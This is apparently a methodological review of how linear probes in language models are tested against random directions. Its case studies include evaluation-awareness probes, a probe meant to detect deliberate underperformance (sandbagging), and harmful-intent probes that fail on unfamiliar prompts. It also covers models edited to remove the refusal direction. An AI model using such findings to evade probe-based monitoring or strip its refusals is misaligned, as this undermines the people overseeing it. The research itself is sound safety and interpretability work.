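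In Al Zami and colleagues' hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question although earlier tests showed they knew it. For Llama 3.3 70B, the random threshold was 0.926. A direction from earlier work, based on the difference between deceptive and honest role-play, scored 0.593. Al Zami and colleagues added ten roles about knowing and not knowing, which raised the score to 0.912, still below the threshold.

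Wording probably explains much of the high threshold. Of the 139 lies, 125 denied knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Scoring replies only by whether they denied knowledge would give an AUROC of 0.916.

Al Zami and colleagues therefore also tested Llama only on replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The random threshold fell to 0.733, still above the roughly 0.58 expected if the scores had carried no class information. Activations at the reply also reflect the question before it, and the questions differed.

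They ran similar tests on three other models and included a "knowledge direction" built from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could. The same scripted denial followed every question, so the wording of the reply couldn't contribute to this direction.

| Model | Random threshold (97.5th percentile) | Best role-play direction | Knowledge direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.733 | 0.721 | 0.793 |
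| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.755 | 0.784 | 0.840 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.584 | 0.550 | 0.602 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.622 | 0.624 | 0.585 |

The knowledge direction clearly passed on Llama and Mistral. It narrowly passed on Qwen, where its 95% interval of 0.545 to 0.655 includes the threshold, and failed on Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies. Mistral's test had 1,223 replies, more than six times as many as Llama's, but its random threshold was no lower. More replies reduce sampling noise but not the differences between the questions.

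Passing a random-direction control doesn't show that a direction tracks what the model knows. An ordinary supervised probe also passed on Llama, with an AUROC of 0.779, and the gap between it and the knowledge direction was within the margin of error. The knowledge direction may also reflect the type of question, since a text classifier could tell answerable from unanswerable questions 95% of the time.

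Results on models fine-tuned to hide the user's gender were also mixed. The knowledge direction scored 0.861 on Llama, above the threshold of 0.824, but 0.440 on Mistral, below the threshold of 0.765.

Al Zami and colleagues added a control built more like the knowledge direction. They split the same questions into balanced groups and took the difference between the groups. None of 1,000 such directions did as well as the knowledge direction on Llama's identical replies. The researchers had planned to use plain random splits, but these were uninformative, perhaps because uneven splits kept some of the real difference.

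The controls for the role-play direction were built from 35 unrelated roles, divided at random into "deceptive" and "honest" groups. The direction with the ten added roles had an average AUROC of 0.916 over transfers between datasets, above the controls' 97.5th percentile of 0.828. But on the lies about knowledge, its 0.912 was below the controls' 0.938. Adding the ten roles raised the average AUROC over five datasets by 0.101, but about one in six random expansions raised it by at least as much.

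## Comparing the probe with random directions layer by layer

A probe's AUROC can change a lot from one layer to the next, and so can the spread of the random directions' AUROCs. Researchers therefore score the probe and the random directions at every layer, then plot the probe's AUROC over a band that contains most of the random directions' AUROCs. The plot shows at which layers, if any, the probe does better than most random directions.

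### The procedure

Before computing any scores, the researcher decides which layers to test, which tokens to use, how to draw the random directions, and whether an AUROC below 0.5 counts as a result. She then takes these steps:

1. At each layer, score every test example with the probe and compute its AUROC.
2. Draw K random directions at that layer, score the same examples with each of them in the same way, and compute their AUROCs.
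3. Find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the K random AUROCs. The band between them contains the middle 95%.
4. Compute the empirical p-value, (1 + m)/(K + 1), where m is the number of random directions with an AUROC at least as far from 0.5 as the probe's.
5. When every layer has a p-value, correct the p-values for the number of layers.
6. Conclude that the probe beats random directions only at layers where it lies outside the band and its corrected p-value is below the chosen threshold, usually 0.05.

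With few draws, the edges of the band are imprecise. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes a small model at 32 points during training and compares each probe with 20 randomized versions. The 95th percentile of the 20 random scores lies between the two highest, so a probe can exceed it without beating all 20.

### Correcting for the number of layers

A random direction has a 5% chance of falling outside the 95% band at a given layer. Over 21 layers, it would fall outside about once on average. If the layers were independent, it would have a 66% chance of falling outside at least once. A probe that falls outside the band at one or two layers may therefore be no better than a random direction.

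The Holm correction deals with this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of layers, the next smallest by one less, and so on. If a corrected value comes out lower than the one before it, the researcher raises it to match. With 21 layers, if the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.04, they become 0.021, 0.04 and 0.76. The correction is valid even when neighbouring layers give similar scores, but in that case it is stricter than necessary.

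It also requires many draws. With 21 layers, reaching a corrected p-value of 0.05 takes at least 419 random directions.

The main alternative is a max-statistic test, which compares the probe's best layer with the best layer of each random draw. Shuffled labels work well for this test because the researcher can apply the same shuffle at every layer, which preserves the real similarity between layers.

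The best of many scores can be high by chance. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) measured how far apart demographic groups lie in Mistral-7B's activations and correlated this with how differently the groups answer survey questions. Robbani searched 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The best head reached a correlation of 0.45 to 0.74, depending on the type of group. With shuffled group labels, the 95th percentile for the best head was still 0.34 to 0.46. All six real correlations exceeded the 95th percentile for their type of group, though the 0.45 for groups defined by race and religion did so less clearly (p = 0.0155). When Robbani chose the head on one part of the data and scored it on another, the highest correlation fell from 0.74 to around 0.6.

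Averaging over layers hides how high a control can score at its best layer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on whether answers to medical questions were correct, using four models and four writing styles. With shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer for each of the 16 combinations of model and style averaged 0.557, and the highest reached 0.622. The probes with real labels scored 0.71 to 0.77, above all the shuffled ones. A real probe with a best-layer AUROC of 0.60 would have looked good compared with 0.488, even though shuffled labels produced scores as high as 0.622.

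A researcher can avoid the correction by testing a single quantity chosen in advance. *Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting whether a model has seen benchmark questions during training, combines the scores from all layers into one contrast and tests only that. However, this test can't identify which layer is responsible for the result.

### Reading the two curves

When the probe and many random directions all score far from 0.5, the classes separate along many directions in activation space. The probe may still track the intended concept, but its AUROC is not evidence that it does. The researcher should look for text differences between the classes and, if possible, build a better-matched set of prompts.

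In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, only the probe scored high. If the random directions' scores do fall in a narrow band, the trained direction separates the classes much better than most directions do. But one word that appears only in the testing prompts could produce the same pattern.

If the probe and the random directions all score near 0.5, the probe's direction carries little information about these labels. Another direction might carry more, which the researcher can check by training a new probe on the test contrast. The labels may also be unreliable. An informal 2026 study of Llama 3.1 8B, *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, used an evaluation-awareness direction to predict which questions the model would deliberately get wrong. The AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.55 at every layer tested, about what chance would produce with 100 items in one class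 and 53 in the other. But two methods of labeling answers as deliberately wrong agreed on only 54% of the items, so a perfect detector for one set of labels would have done badly on the other.

The random-direction band matters most when a probe scores well below 0.5. If the band is wide, the probe's direction may just happen to point the wrong way along some difference between the prompts. If the band is narrow and the probe lies below it, the probe separates the classes but ranks them in reverse. This can happen when the concept coincides with one format in the training prompts and another in the test prompts.

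### A conflict probe in Qwen2.5-7B

Yu-Feng Yen followed this procedure in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*. Automated fact-checkers often begin by having a language model split a passage into short claims. If the passage contains an error, the model may replace it with what it remembers, and the fact-checker then checks a claim that isn't in the passage. Yen wanted to know whether this involves the same internal process as a better-studied problem, in which a model answers a question from memory even though the text it was given contradicts the answer. If so, a probe trained on question answering should also work on the claims.

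Yen trained the probe on 852 activations from NQ-Swap, a dataset that replaces the correct answer in a passage with a wrong one of the same type. The probe was a logistic regression, trained separately at each layer to distinguish passages that conflict with the model's memory from those that don't.

For the test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote biographies of well-known people, and Yen changed a year in 176 of them. Yen then instructed the model to split each biography into claims and correct any errors. It restored the original year in 108 claims and copied the altered year in 62. Both groups of claims came from the same version of the biographies and the same instruction, so the biography version and the instruction could not explain a difference between the groups. Yen scored the last token of each claim without retraining the probe.

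| Layer | Probe AUROC | Upper edge of the random band |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 19 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 28 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 28, the last layer. If the scores carried no information about the two groups, AUROCs would have a standard deviation of about 0.046, and 0.98 would be more than ten standard deviations above 0.5. By that standard, about 15 of the 21 layers would be significant, including layer 13, where the AUROC was 0.28.

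Comparing the probe with 1,000 isotropic random directions changes this conclusion. Their AUROC band ran from 0.09 to 0.91 at layer 28 and was at least 0.6 wide at every layer. The probe fell outside the band only at layer 28. Yen had decided beforehand to claim that most layers carry a transferable signal only if the probe beat the controls at half of the layers or more, so that claim failed.

At layer 25, the 95% confidence interval for the probe's AUROC was 0.77 to 0.91, well above 0.5. This interval describes how much the AUROC might change with a different sample of claims. It doesn't replace the band, which describes how much the AUROC changes with a different direction. The scores were stable when Yen generated all the claims again, with standard deviations of at most 0.025. Yen notes that this isn't evidence of a signal, since any fixed direction would give a stable AUROC on similar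 claims.

Yen then drew 2,000 new directions from each of three families and applied the Holm correction across the 21 layers. The last column below follows from the reported p-values.

| Random directions | Corrected p-value at layer 28 | Directions at least as extreme as the probe, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.02 | 1 |
| Matched to the covariance of the training activations | 0.01 | 0 |
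| Matched to the covariance of the claim activations | 0.15 | 13 |

No other layer gave a significant result with any of the three families. So the evidence for a shared process comes from one layer and depends on which directions count as arbitrary. The third comparison may be too strict if the covariance of the claims includes the difference between the two groups.

Yen also trained probes on NQ-Swap with shuffled labels. The real probe fell outside the band for these probes at four layers, but at two of those layers, 23 and 25, it was well inside the band for isotropic directions. The 100 shuffled-label probes were too few for any layer to remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

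Yen did not test why the random bands were so wide, but the last token may partly explain it. The year came at the end of 39 of the 62 copied claims, but only 22 of the 108 restored claims. A score based only on whether a claim ended with the year would have an AUROC of 0.71. The activation of a year probably differs in many ways from that of an ordinary word, so many random directions would pick up the difference. The probe must also use something else, because at layer 28 its AUROC was 0.99 on the claims that ended with the year and 0.98 on the others.

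Probes trained directly on the claims did even better, with AUROCs of 0.98 to 1.00 at every layer. Yen kept all claims about the same person in one fold, so these probes couldn't succeed by recognizing people. In a second comparison, they scored 0.96 to 0.98 at separating claims in which the model contradicted the biography from claims that the biography supported. They reached 1.00 even when both groups consisted of supported claims and only the version of the biography differed. Some direction separates almost any two groups of these claims, so a high AUROC does little to show what distinguishes the groups.

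At layer 28, the NQ-Swap probe also scored 0.76 on the two versions of the biographies, so it may partly reflect the text or the instruction, although 0.76 is within the random band. But it scored only 0.665 at telling recalled details from copied ones in biographies without an altered year. This suggests that the 0.98 doesn't simply reflect recalling versus copying, although the recalled details in this check were of a different kind.

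The last layer also differs from the others because the software library Yen used normalizes its activations before returning them. This step divides each activation by its own size and multiplies each axis by a learned weight. Because the scaling varies between activations and between axes, it can change the order of the scores. The average length of the activations fell from 393 at layer 27 to 273 at layer 28.

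The comparison within layer 28 is still fair, because the probe and the random directions all use normalized activations. The rise from 0.77 at layer 27 to 0.98 at layer 28 is harder to interpret, since the normalization could account for part of it. Scoring the last layer before normalization would show how much. Yen also hasn't tested whether the probe reflects the model's next-token prediction, which the last layer prepares.

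Choosing a layer in advance by the probe's accuracy on held-out NQ-Swap examples would not have helped much. That accuracy was higher at layer 20 (0.88) than at layer 28 (0.82), but the probe scored only 0.63 on the claims at layer 20.

An earlier version of the pipeline made even the held-out accuracy unreliable. NQ-Swap stores each example as a pair, one with a conflict and one without, and a random split often put one half in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe was then trained on a near-copy of the test item with the opposite label. This lowered the accuracy at layer 8 to 0.244, compared with 0.56 when Yen kept the pairs together.

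### Why the best layer is often uncertain

If a probe scores almost equally well at several layers, small changes in the test items can change which layer has the highest score. Yet researchers often report the highest-scoring layer as the place where a model represents a concept.

Suppose two layers have true AUROCs of 0.800 and 0.795. With 200 prompts in each class, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.022. Both layers use the same prompts, so their errors are strongly correlated. If the correlation is 0.9, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of about 0.010, and the worse layer has the higher estimate in about 31% of samples. With ten layers this close, at least one of the others would often have a higher estimate than the best layer.

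Noël used bootstrapping to measure how much the best layer varies for the evaluation-awareness probes that Manek had published. This method repeatedly draws a new set of items at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and finds the best layer for each set. The best layer moved across 26% of the model's layers in the median case (about seven layers in a 28-layer model) and 83% in the most extreme one. Some models had the same best layer in every draw, while others had up to 11 different ones. The peak AUROCs varied much less, from 0.675 to 0.873.

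Noël's result shows that the position of the highest score is too imprecise to establish Manek's conclusion that the best layer moves to a different relative depth in larger models. It doesn't refute that conclusion.

Noël initially recommended leaving out the first and last layers, which behave differently from the rest. That advice came from the same results it was meant to improve, so Noël tested it on new prompts. The estimated effect on how reliably the scores distinguish models ranged from −0.283 to +0.244, so leaving those layers out could help or hurt. Noël withdrew the advice and now recommends reporting how often each layer ranks first.

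Researchers can also report every layer that the data can't distinguish from the best one. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses a similar approach to compare options for a setting used to build its directions. It estimates the standard error of the gap between each option and the best one, then groups the best option with any whose gap is within one standard error. In one case, the best option had an AUROC of 0.960 and the next was 0.0065 lower, with a standard error of 0.0023, so the best option stood alone. The same rule works for layers, but it needs the standard error of the gap because the standard errors of the separate AUROCs are larger and would make too many layers look equivalent.

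A flat curve is fine if the researcher only wants a working detector. In three of the four model families that Llorente-Saguer tested for harmful requests, the probes had AUROCs above 0.92 from the early layers onward, so almost any layer would work. The layer mattered more in the Qwen2.5 family, where AUROCs fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20. For one of these models, the layer chosen using validation data was layer 22, where the AUROC was 0.975.

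The best layer can also depend on the test prompts. In *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, a direction for evaluation awareness had an AUROC of about 0.99 at layer 24 on new questions with the same framings as in training. On framings absent from training, the AUROC at that layer fell to 0.635, about the same as for random directions, prompt length and simple format features (0.64). Layers 8, 12 and 14 scored 0.910, 0.898 and 0.865 on the new framings. The study's explanation is that layer 24 had picked up the phrases that announced a test in the training prompts. This is one direction in one model, but it shows why comparing layers on prompts with familiar framings can lead to choosing the wrong layer.

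### What a high score at the embedding layer means

Layer 0 is the embedding layer, where each token has its initial vector and the model hasn't yet combined information from different tokens. If a probe separates the classes there, the words alone are enough to distinguish them, so a high AUROC at later layers doesn't show that the model computed the distinction.

Leung (2026) illustrates this in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* with two small experiments on Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers. The first used sentences with positive or negative adjectives. None of the adjectives in the 48 test sentences appeared in the probe's training data, yet the probe classified all 48 correctly at layer 0. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so the probe could classify "glorious" correctly after learning from "wonderful".

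In the second experiment, some sentences also negated the adjective, so that "wonderful" and "not terrible" counted as positive, and "terrible" and "not wonderful" as negative. A linear probe on averaged embeddings can't solve this task, because it would have to score "wonderful" above "terrible" without "not" and below it with "not". Adding "not" has the same effect on both averages, so it can't reverse the order of their scores.

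Accuracy on the 64 test sentences was 0.500 at layer 0. Over the next seven layers it was 0.59, 0.64, 0.56, 0.73, 0.88, 0.97 and 0.98, and it reached 1.000 at layer 8. With 64 sentences, the standard error at chance accuracy is about 0.06, so the increase is clear only from layer 4 onward. Both experiments ended with near-perfect probes, but only the second shows the model combining words. Leung cautions that the curve shows at which layers a linear probe can read the result, not which parts of the model produce it.

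Other studies also found high scores in very early layers. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, the difference-of-means direction between reasoning and memorisation had an AUROC of 0.992 at the first layer and reached 1.0 at about layer 18. The prompts were therefore almost fully separable before the model had done much processing.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) shows how such probes can fail on new data. In Gemma 3 4B, a first-layer probe for malicious prompts was 94.2% accurate on prompts like those in training, but only 24.0% accurate on prompts from other sources. Probes at the middle and last layers were more than 99% accurate on familiar prompts, but only 38.4% and 34.2% accurate on the others. Since accuracy on prompts from other sources improved only a little at later layers, the later probes probably relied on many of the same cues as the first-layer probe. In a separate test, the classifiers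 flagged 40–80% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

Random directions are also useful at layer 0, where each one gives every token an arbitrary score. Averaging these scores over the prompt produces an arbitrarily weighted word count, so a wide random band at layer 0 means that the two sets differ broadly in vocabulary. If the band is narrow at layer 0 and widens in later layers, the separation depends on how the model combines the words, which can reflect the order and layout of the text as well as its meaning.

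The layer 0 check depends on which tokens the researcher probes. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, uses the final token of the prompt, which is the same in every version of an item. The embedding at that position is therefore identical, and the AUROC at layer 0 is exactly 0.500, whatever the rest of the prompt contains. For many chat models, every prompt likewise ends with the same formatting tokens. A researcher who probes the last token should also average the embeddings over the whole prompt, because a last-token score of 0.5 at layer 0 doesn't show whether the wording differs.

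## Testing whether a located direction is a specific subspace

If a probe beats random directions at some layer, the class difference lies along its direction more than along most others. But other directions may separate the classes just as well, the probe's direction may reflect the training prompts more than the concept, and the model may not use it. A higher AUROC doesn't rule out any of these, so researchers need other tests.

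### Several directions can separate the same prompts

Two directions can both have a high AUROC even if they are nearly perpendicular. If activations vary equally on every axis, a direction at an angle θ to the best probe has a separation of

d′ = D × cos θ

where D is the best probe's separation. In the earlier example with 4,096 axes and R = 0.05, D was about 14 standard deviations. A direction 73 degrees away from the probe keeps 29% of that, which is enough for an AUROC of 0.998. Even at 85 degrees, the AUROC is still 0.81.

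Llorente-Saguer found directions for harmful intent in four small instruction-tuned models, using two methods. One method took the largest value on each axis across the prompt's tokens (max pooling) and adjusted the direction to maximize an approximation of AUROC. The other took the difference of means at the last token of the chat template, which is how Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal. Each direction had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the kind of activation it was fitted on, and most did nearly as well on the other kind.

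| Model | Angle between the directions | Max-pooled direction on last-token activations | Last-token direction on max-pooled activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 78° | 0.966 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 72° | 0.975 | 0.948 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77° | 0.996 | 0.921 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63° | 0.994 | 0.985 |

A researcher can also remove a direction from the activations and train a new probe on what is left. Removing, or projecting out, a direction u means subtracting each activation's component along it:

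h′ = h − (h · u) u

For example, the activation (2, 1, 5) scores 2.0 along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Subtracting 2.0 times that direction leaves (0.8, −0.6, 5), which scores zero along it.

When Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from max-pooled activations, new probes scored within 0.02 of the originals. The last-token direction was therefore not needed to separate those activations.

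Removing a difference-of-means direction from the activations used to compute it had a much larger effect. New probes then scored 0.52 to 0.68 with max pooling and 0.72 to 0.81 at the last token. For Llama, a second, apparently identical test gave 0.60 at the last token instead of 0.81. Llorente-Saguer concludes that each recipe concentrates the harm signal along one direction.

However, AUROC will almost always drop sharply in this test. As in Roger's experiment with CCS, removing the difference of means makes the class averages equal along every direction, at least on the training data. A low AUROC afterwards therefore doesn't rule out that other directions would have worked.

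*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) compares different parts of activation space instead. Du and Hu studied why models answer questions with no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540 degrees. They tested 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on matched pairs of answerable and unanswerable math and code questions.

For each model, Du and Hu found the 100 axes along which the answerable prompts varied most. They then built one difference-of-means direction within those axes, one in the remaining space and one in the full space. They scored held-out prompts by their cosine with each direction and averaged the folded AUROCs over the 22 combinations of model and dataset.

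| Part of activation space | Average folded AUROC |
|---|---|
| Top 100 axes only | 0.890 |
| Full space | 0.907 |
| Top 100 axes removed | 0.939 |

Removing the top axes improved on the full space in 19 of the 22 combinations. Du and Hu suggest that those axes mostly carry features that answerable prompts share, such as topic and format. This fits the earlier point that a difference of means gives noisy axes too much weight. A linear classifier with learned weights did about as well in the full space in three of the four combinations they checked.

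The top 100 axes alone still gave 0.890, and any direction within them is perpendicular to any direction in the remaining space. The prompts therefore separate well along at least two perpendicular directions.

Du and Hu's direction for distinguishing harmful from harmless requests also separated answerable from unanswerable math prompts fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.834. Its average cosine with the unanswerability direction from the remaining space was only 0.087.

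### From one direction to a subspace

If several directions carry the class difference, a researcher can describe them together as a subspace. A specific subspace is a small set of directions that carries the difference well beyond what random directions carry. To test one with k directions, the researcher can extend the earlier comparison as follows:

1. Choose k directions on the training data, for example from probes trained on different prompt sets, and make them perpendicular to one another.
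2. Replace each activation with its k scores along these directions.
3. Train a classifier on the k scores of the training prompts and compute its AUROC on held-out prompts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with many sets of k perpendicular random directions.

The random subspaces need the same k because the baseline rises with every added direction. A random subspace keeps a share k/d of the squared gap between the class means on average. If variance is equal on every axis, the best direction inside it has

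d′² ≈ k × R

With R = 0.05, random directions average a folded AUROC of 0.55, while the best direction in a random k-dimensional subspace reaches about 0.69 for k = 10 and 0.94 for k = 100. A chosen 100-dimensional subspace with an AUROC of 0.94 would be no better than a random one. Real classifiers do somewhat worse because they learn the best direction from limited data, but this affects both chosen and random subspaces.

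Du and Hu's comparison of AUROCs has no such random control. A useful control would remove 100 random axes instead of the top 100. In a model with 4,096 axes, this would remove about 2.4% of the variance, so it should barely change the AUROC. If so, the improvement from 0.907 to 0.939 would depend on which axes they removed.

Another test covered subspaces as well as single directions. In four combinations of model and dataset, the 5- and 10-dimensional subspaces for unanswerability still overlapped little with those for refusal.

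### Whether the direction belongs to the concept

A direction can be very stable and still reflect the prompts that produced it. Noël built directions for evaluation awareness in ten models from 36 pairs of framings, matching each of six evaluation framings with each of six deployment framings. One evaluation framing describes a trial in which supervisors watch the session live. The deployment framings include an agent halfway through a job and a private chat with an ordinary person.

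Directions from the same pair of framings were nearly identical, while those from different pairs had a cosine similarity of only 0.375. All framings shared 27.3% of the variance in the directions, while 39.9% depended on the evaluation framing and 31.5% on the deployment framing.

The average cosine of 0.375 includes pairs of directions that share one framing. If the variance shares add up in the usual way, the cosine should be about 0.273 + 0.399 = 0.67 for directions with the same evaluation framing, about 0.59 for those with the same deployment framing, and 0.27 for those with neither in common. Each direction has the same evaluation framing as 5 of the other 35, the same deployment framing as another 5, and neither in common with the remaining 25. The weighted average is therefore 0.375, which matches Noël's measurement.

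If two researchers each write their own framings for both conditions, they should therefore expect a cosine closer to 0.27, or an angle of about 74 degrees. The choice also affects how a probe's AUROC appears to change with model size.

Token averaging doesn't explain the disagreement. When Noël used only the last token, the cosine between directions from different pairs fell slightly, to 0.352, while directions from the same pair still had a cosine of 0.984.

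The directions from different framings do have something in common, because their cosines are higher than the 0.03 or so typical of random directions in a space with 1,000 axes. Averaging directions from several framings should make this common part a larger share of the result. Given Noël's variance shares, a direction from one pair has a cosine of about 0.52 with the common part, and an average over ten unrelated pairs would reach about 0.89.

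The part that the directions share across framings may partly reflect vocabulary rather than the concept of being tested, because descriptions of evaluations tend to mention supervisors, scores or reviews. But a model could also represent both a monitored trial and a public leaderboard as tests while representing how they differ. A researcher can learn more by testing the averaged direction on framings that were left out of the average and use different vocabulary, and by scoring random directions on the same prompts.

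### Removing a direction and comparing it with random ones

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, removed directions for 17 concepts, including deception, negation and urgency, from 29 models. Each direction was a difference of means over about 250 pairs of texts, one of which expressed the concept. Henry removed it just after the stretch of layers where the classes were furthest apart, then measured their separation at the last layer as

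S = |δ| / √(tr(Σ))

where Σ is the average of the two class covariances. S is therefore the square root of R, the ratio that determines how well random directions separate the classes.

Removing the concept direction reduced S by 66.3% on average over 472 combinations of concept and model, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. In every combination, the concept direction had a larger effect than any of the ten random directions.

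That perfect record leaves out 21 of the original 493 combinations, in which removing the concept direction didn't reduce the separation. Most of these came from two GPT-2 models.

The more serious problem is that removing a random unit direction u has almost no effect on any pair of prompt sets. It reduces the squared gap between the class means, |δ|², by (δ · u)², which averages |δ|²/d in a space with d axes. With 4,096 axes, the average reduction is 0.024%. Henry's models had between 512 and 5,120 axes, which gives average reductions from 0.195% down to 0.02%, so the measured 0.07% is about what we would expect from their width.

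Random directions are a much stronger control for AUROC than for tests that remove a direction, because they can separate the classes well while capturing little of the gap between them. Removing them would have almost no effect, even on prompt sets where most random directions reach an AUROC of 0.9.

Henry also warns against reading much into the ratio of the two reductions, which had a median of about 2,550. Doubling a model's width roughly doubles this ratio, even if the concept direction is no more important.

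A direction that tracks a template would pass this control easily. If two prompt sets differ only in their template, the difference of means captures the template, and removing that direction makes the class means coincide at that layer. Only later layers can separate them again. In 111 of the original 493 combinations, Henry removed the direction at the last layer, so no later layer could do this. The result therefore shows that the direction carries the class difference, but not that the difference is the named concept.

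Stricter controls would remove directions that carry more of the activations' variance, such as top principal components, shuffled-label directions or directions for unrelated concepts.

Henry's tests of the chosen layers show how much an unequal control can affect a result. At first, removing directions at those layers reduced the separation more than removing one at another layer in 94.5% of 382 comparisons. But each combination had an average of 2.57 chosen layers, which were also deeper than the single control layer. When Henry matched the number of layers and their depth, the difference held in only 53.3% of 493 comparisons, close to chance. Henry withdrew the claim that the chosen layers were better places to intervene.

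Removing a direction can also have little effect because the direction was poorly estimated. In Gemma 2 2B, directions estimated from two halves of the text pairs had a cosine of only 0.76, compared with about 0.97 in seven other models. In a companion analysis, removing the estimated direction from Gemma left the AUROC for held-out texts at 0.95, while the same step in GPT-2 lowered it from 0.995 to 0.64. The concept was still readable in Gemma because the estimate had missed part of the class difference.

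### Whether the model uses the direction

A probe can read information from a model's activations even when the model doesn't act on it. Llorente-Saguer included models whose weights others had edited to remove the refusal direction. These models no longer refused harmful requests as the originals did, but probes for harmful intent scored within 0.003 of those on the unedited models.

Henry planned to measure how removing the directions affects the models' output but hasn't yet, so the 66.3% applies only to their activations.

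An informal 2026 experiment compared using a direction u to detect, steer and remove a behaviour. Steering subtracts the same multiple of the direction from every activation, h − αu. This tests whether shifting the activations is enough to change the behaviour, and a large shift may work even if the model does not normally use that direction. Removing the direction, h − (h · u)u, subtracts only each activation's component along u and tests whether the behaviour depends on that component.

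The experiment used both the difference of means and logistic regression to build directions for refusal and sycophancy. The write-up reports that every direction detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91 and could steer it, but the results table lists 0.49 for one direction on Mistral 7B. Removing the directions worked much less consistently.

| Model and behaviour | Removing the difference of means reduced it | Removing the logistic regression direction reduced it |
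|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 2, refusal | No, it rose by 3 percentage points | Yes |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Yes | No |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | No | No at three of four checkpoints |

According to the write-up, the difference of means failed in these cases because other properties, such as formality or length, also vary with the label. If these properties dominate the direction, removing it mostly deletes them and leaves what the model uses. For Gemma, removing the axis of greatest within-class variation before computing the direction changed the result from a 3-point rise in refusals to a 17-point fall.

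The proposed experiment compares the directions computed with and without that axis. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.80, the researcher uses the ordinary difference of means. Otherwise, she uses the adjusted one. She then removes the chosen direction and checks whether the behaviour changes. In 22 cases, this rule found all 17 directions that worked and flagged the other five. However, the threshold came from the same cases, so it needs testing on new ones.

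If removing a direction doesn't change the model's output, the model may still use the information that direction encodes. It may be able to read the same information from another direction, or later layers may reconstruct the information after an earlier layer loses it. When the output does change, a control is still necessary, because the edit could have disrupted the model in an unrelated way.

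Steering experiments need the same caution. Du and Hu added their unanswerability direction to activations during text generation and compared it with a random direction of the same length. In Mistral 7B, adding the unanswerability direction increased the share of answerable questions the model treated as invalid by 33 percentage points more than the random direction did for math, and 35 points more for code. Subtracting it had the opposite effect on unanswerable questions the model had originally treated as invalid, with corresponding differences of 38 and 44 points.

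The other three models gave less consistent results, and their output often broke down at high strengths. Across the four models, only 10 of 24 tests showed an effect of at least 30 points. Language models helped label the responses, and the first author reviewed only the uncertain cases.

Without steering, the models still gave answers such as cot(−540°) = 0. Du and Hu argue that the models represent the absence of a valid answer but don't connect this representation to the mechanism that produces refusals. The steering results fit this explanation, since changing the activations along the direction can change the response. The results don't show how much the models rely on that direction without steering.

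## What the control did to published evaluation-awareness scores

Noël's reanalysis is the fullest test so far of published probe scores against content-free directions. It covers two studies that applied the same probing method to the same 400 stages_oversight prompts but disagreed about whether evaluation awareness grows with model size.

### The two claims

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues published their study in the proceedings of a workshop at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. They scored each model by how far the AUROC of its best layer was from 0.5, so a score of 0.2 means an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3. They described scores as rising with model size according to a power law, meaning that the score is proportional to size raised to a fixed power, and suggested using this law to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

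Noël reports a correlation of 0.600 between score and model size, so size accounts for about 36% of the variance in the scores. With only 15 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.13 to 0.85. Even before any correction, then, the data support an upward trend much better than they support a precise law.

Manek tested that claim on 11 models and rejected it. Scores rose and fell with increasing size across the six Qwen 2.5 models, and tended to fall across the three Gemma 2 models. Manek's main claim was that the best layer comes earlier in larger models, but Noël's bootstrap showed that the position of the best layer is too unstable to establish this. Manek lists relying on a single set of test prompts as one of the study's limitations.

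### Published scores against content-free directions

Manek released the probe directions and the question set used to make them, so Noël could build controls for four of the models. For each model, Noël made 200 shuffled-label directions by randomly flipping signs within the question pairs, scored each at its best layer, and averaged the scores to get a baseline.

Manek's released code formats the prompts in two ways, called the system and user renderings, and doesn't record which one produced the published scores. Noël therefore calculated a baseline for each rendering on each model, giving eight comparisons. The baseline was between 70% and 116% of the published score.

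Both ends of that range come from Qwen2.5 models. The 0.5-billion-parameter model had a published score of 0.211, and its baseline was 0.148 under one rendering and 0.206 under the other. The 7-billion-parameter model had a published score of 0.190, which is below both of its baselines, 0.220 and 0.203.

Noël asks whether the published score exceeds the baseline by at least two standard deviations of the control scores, because these percentages don't show how much of a probe's signal is spurious. Even with a baseline at 90% of the score, the difference could be clear if the control directions all scored nearly the same. The smaller Qwen model's score exceeds the baseline by 2.07 standard deviations under one rendering and 0.18 under the other.

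One of the four models passes under the system rendering. Two others pass under the user rendering. None passes under both, but that is a stricter test than the published scores need to meet. If all four scores came from the same rendering, either one or two models pass, and the released code doesn't show which.

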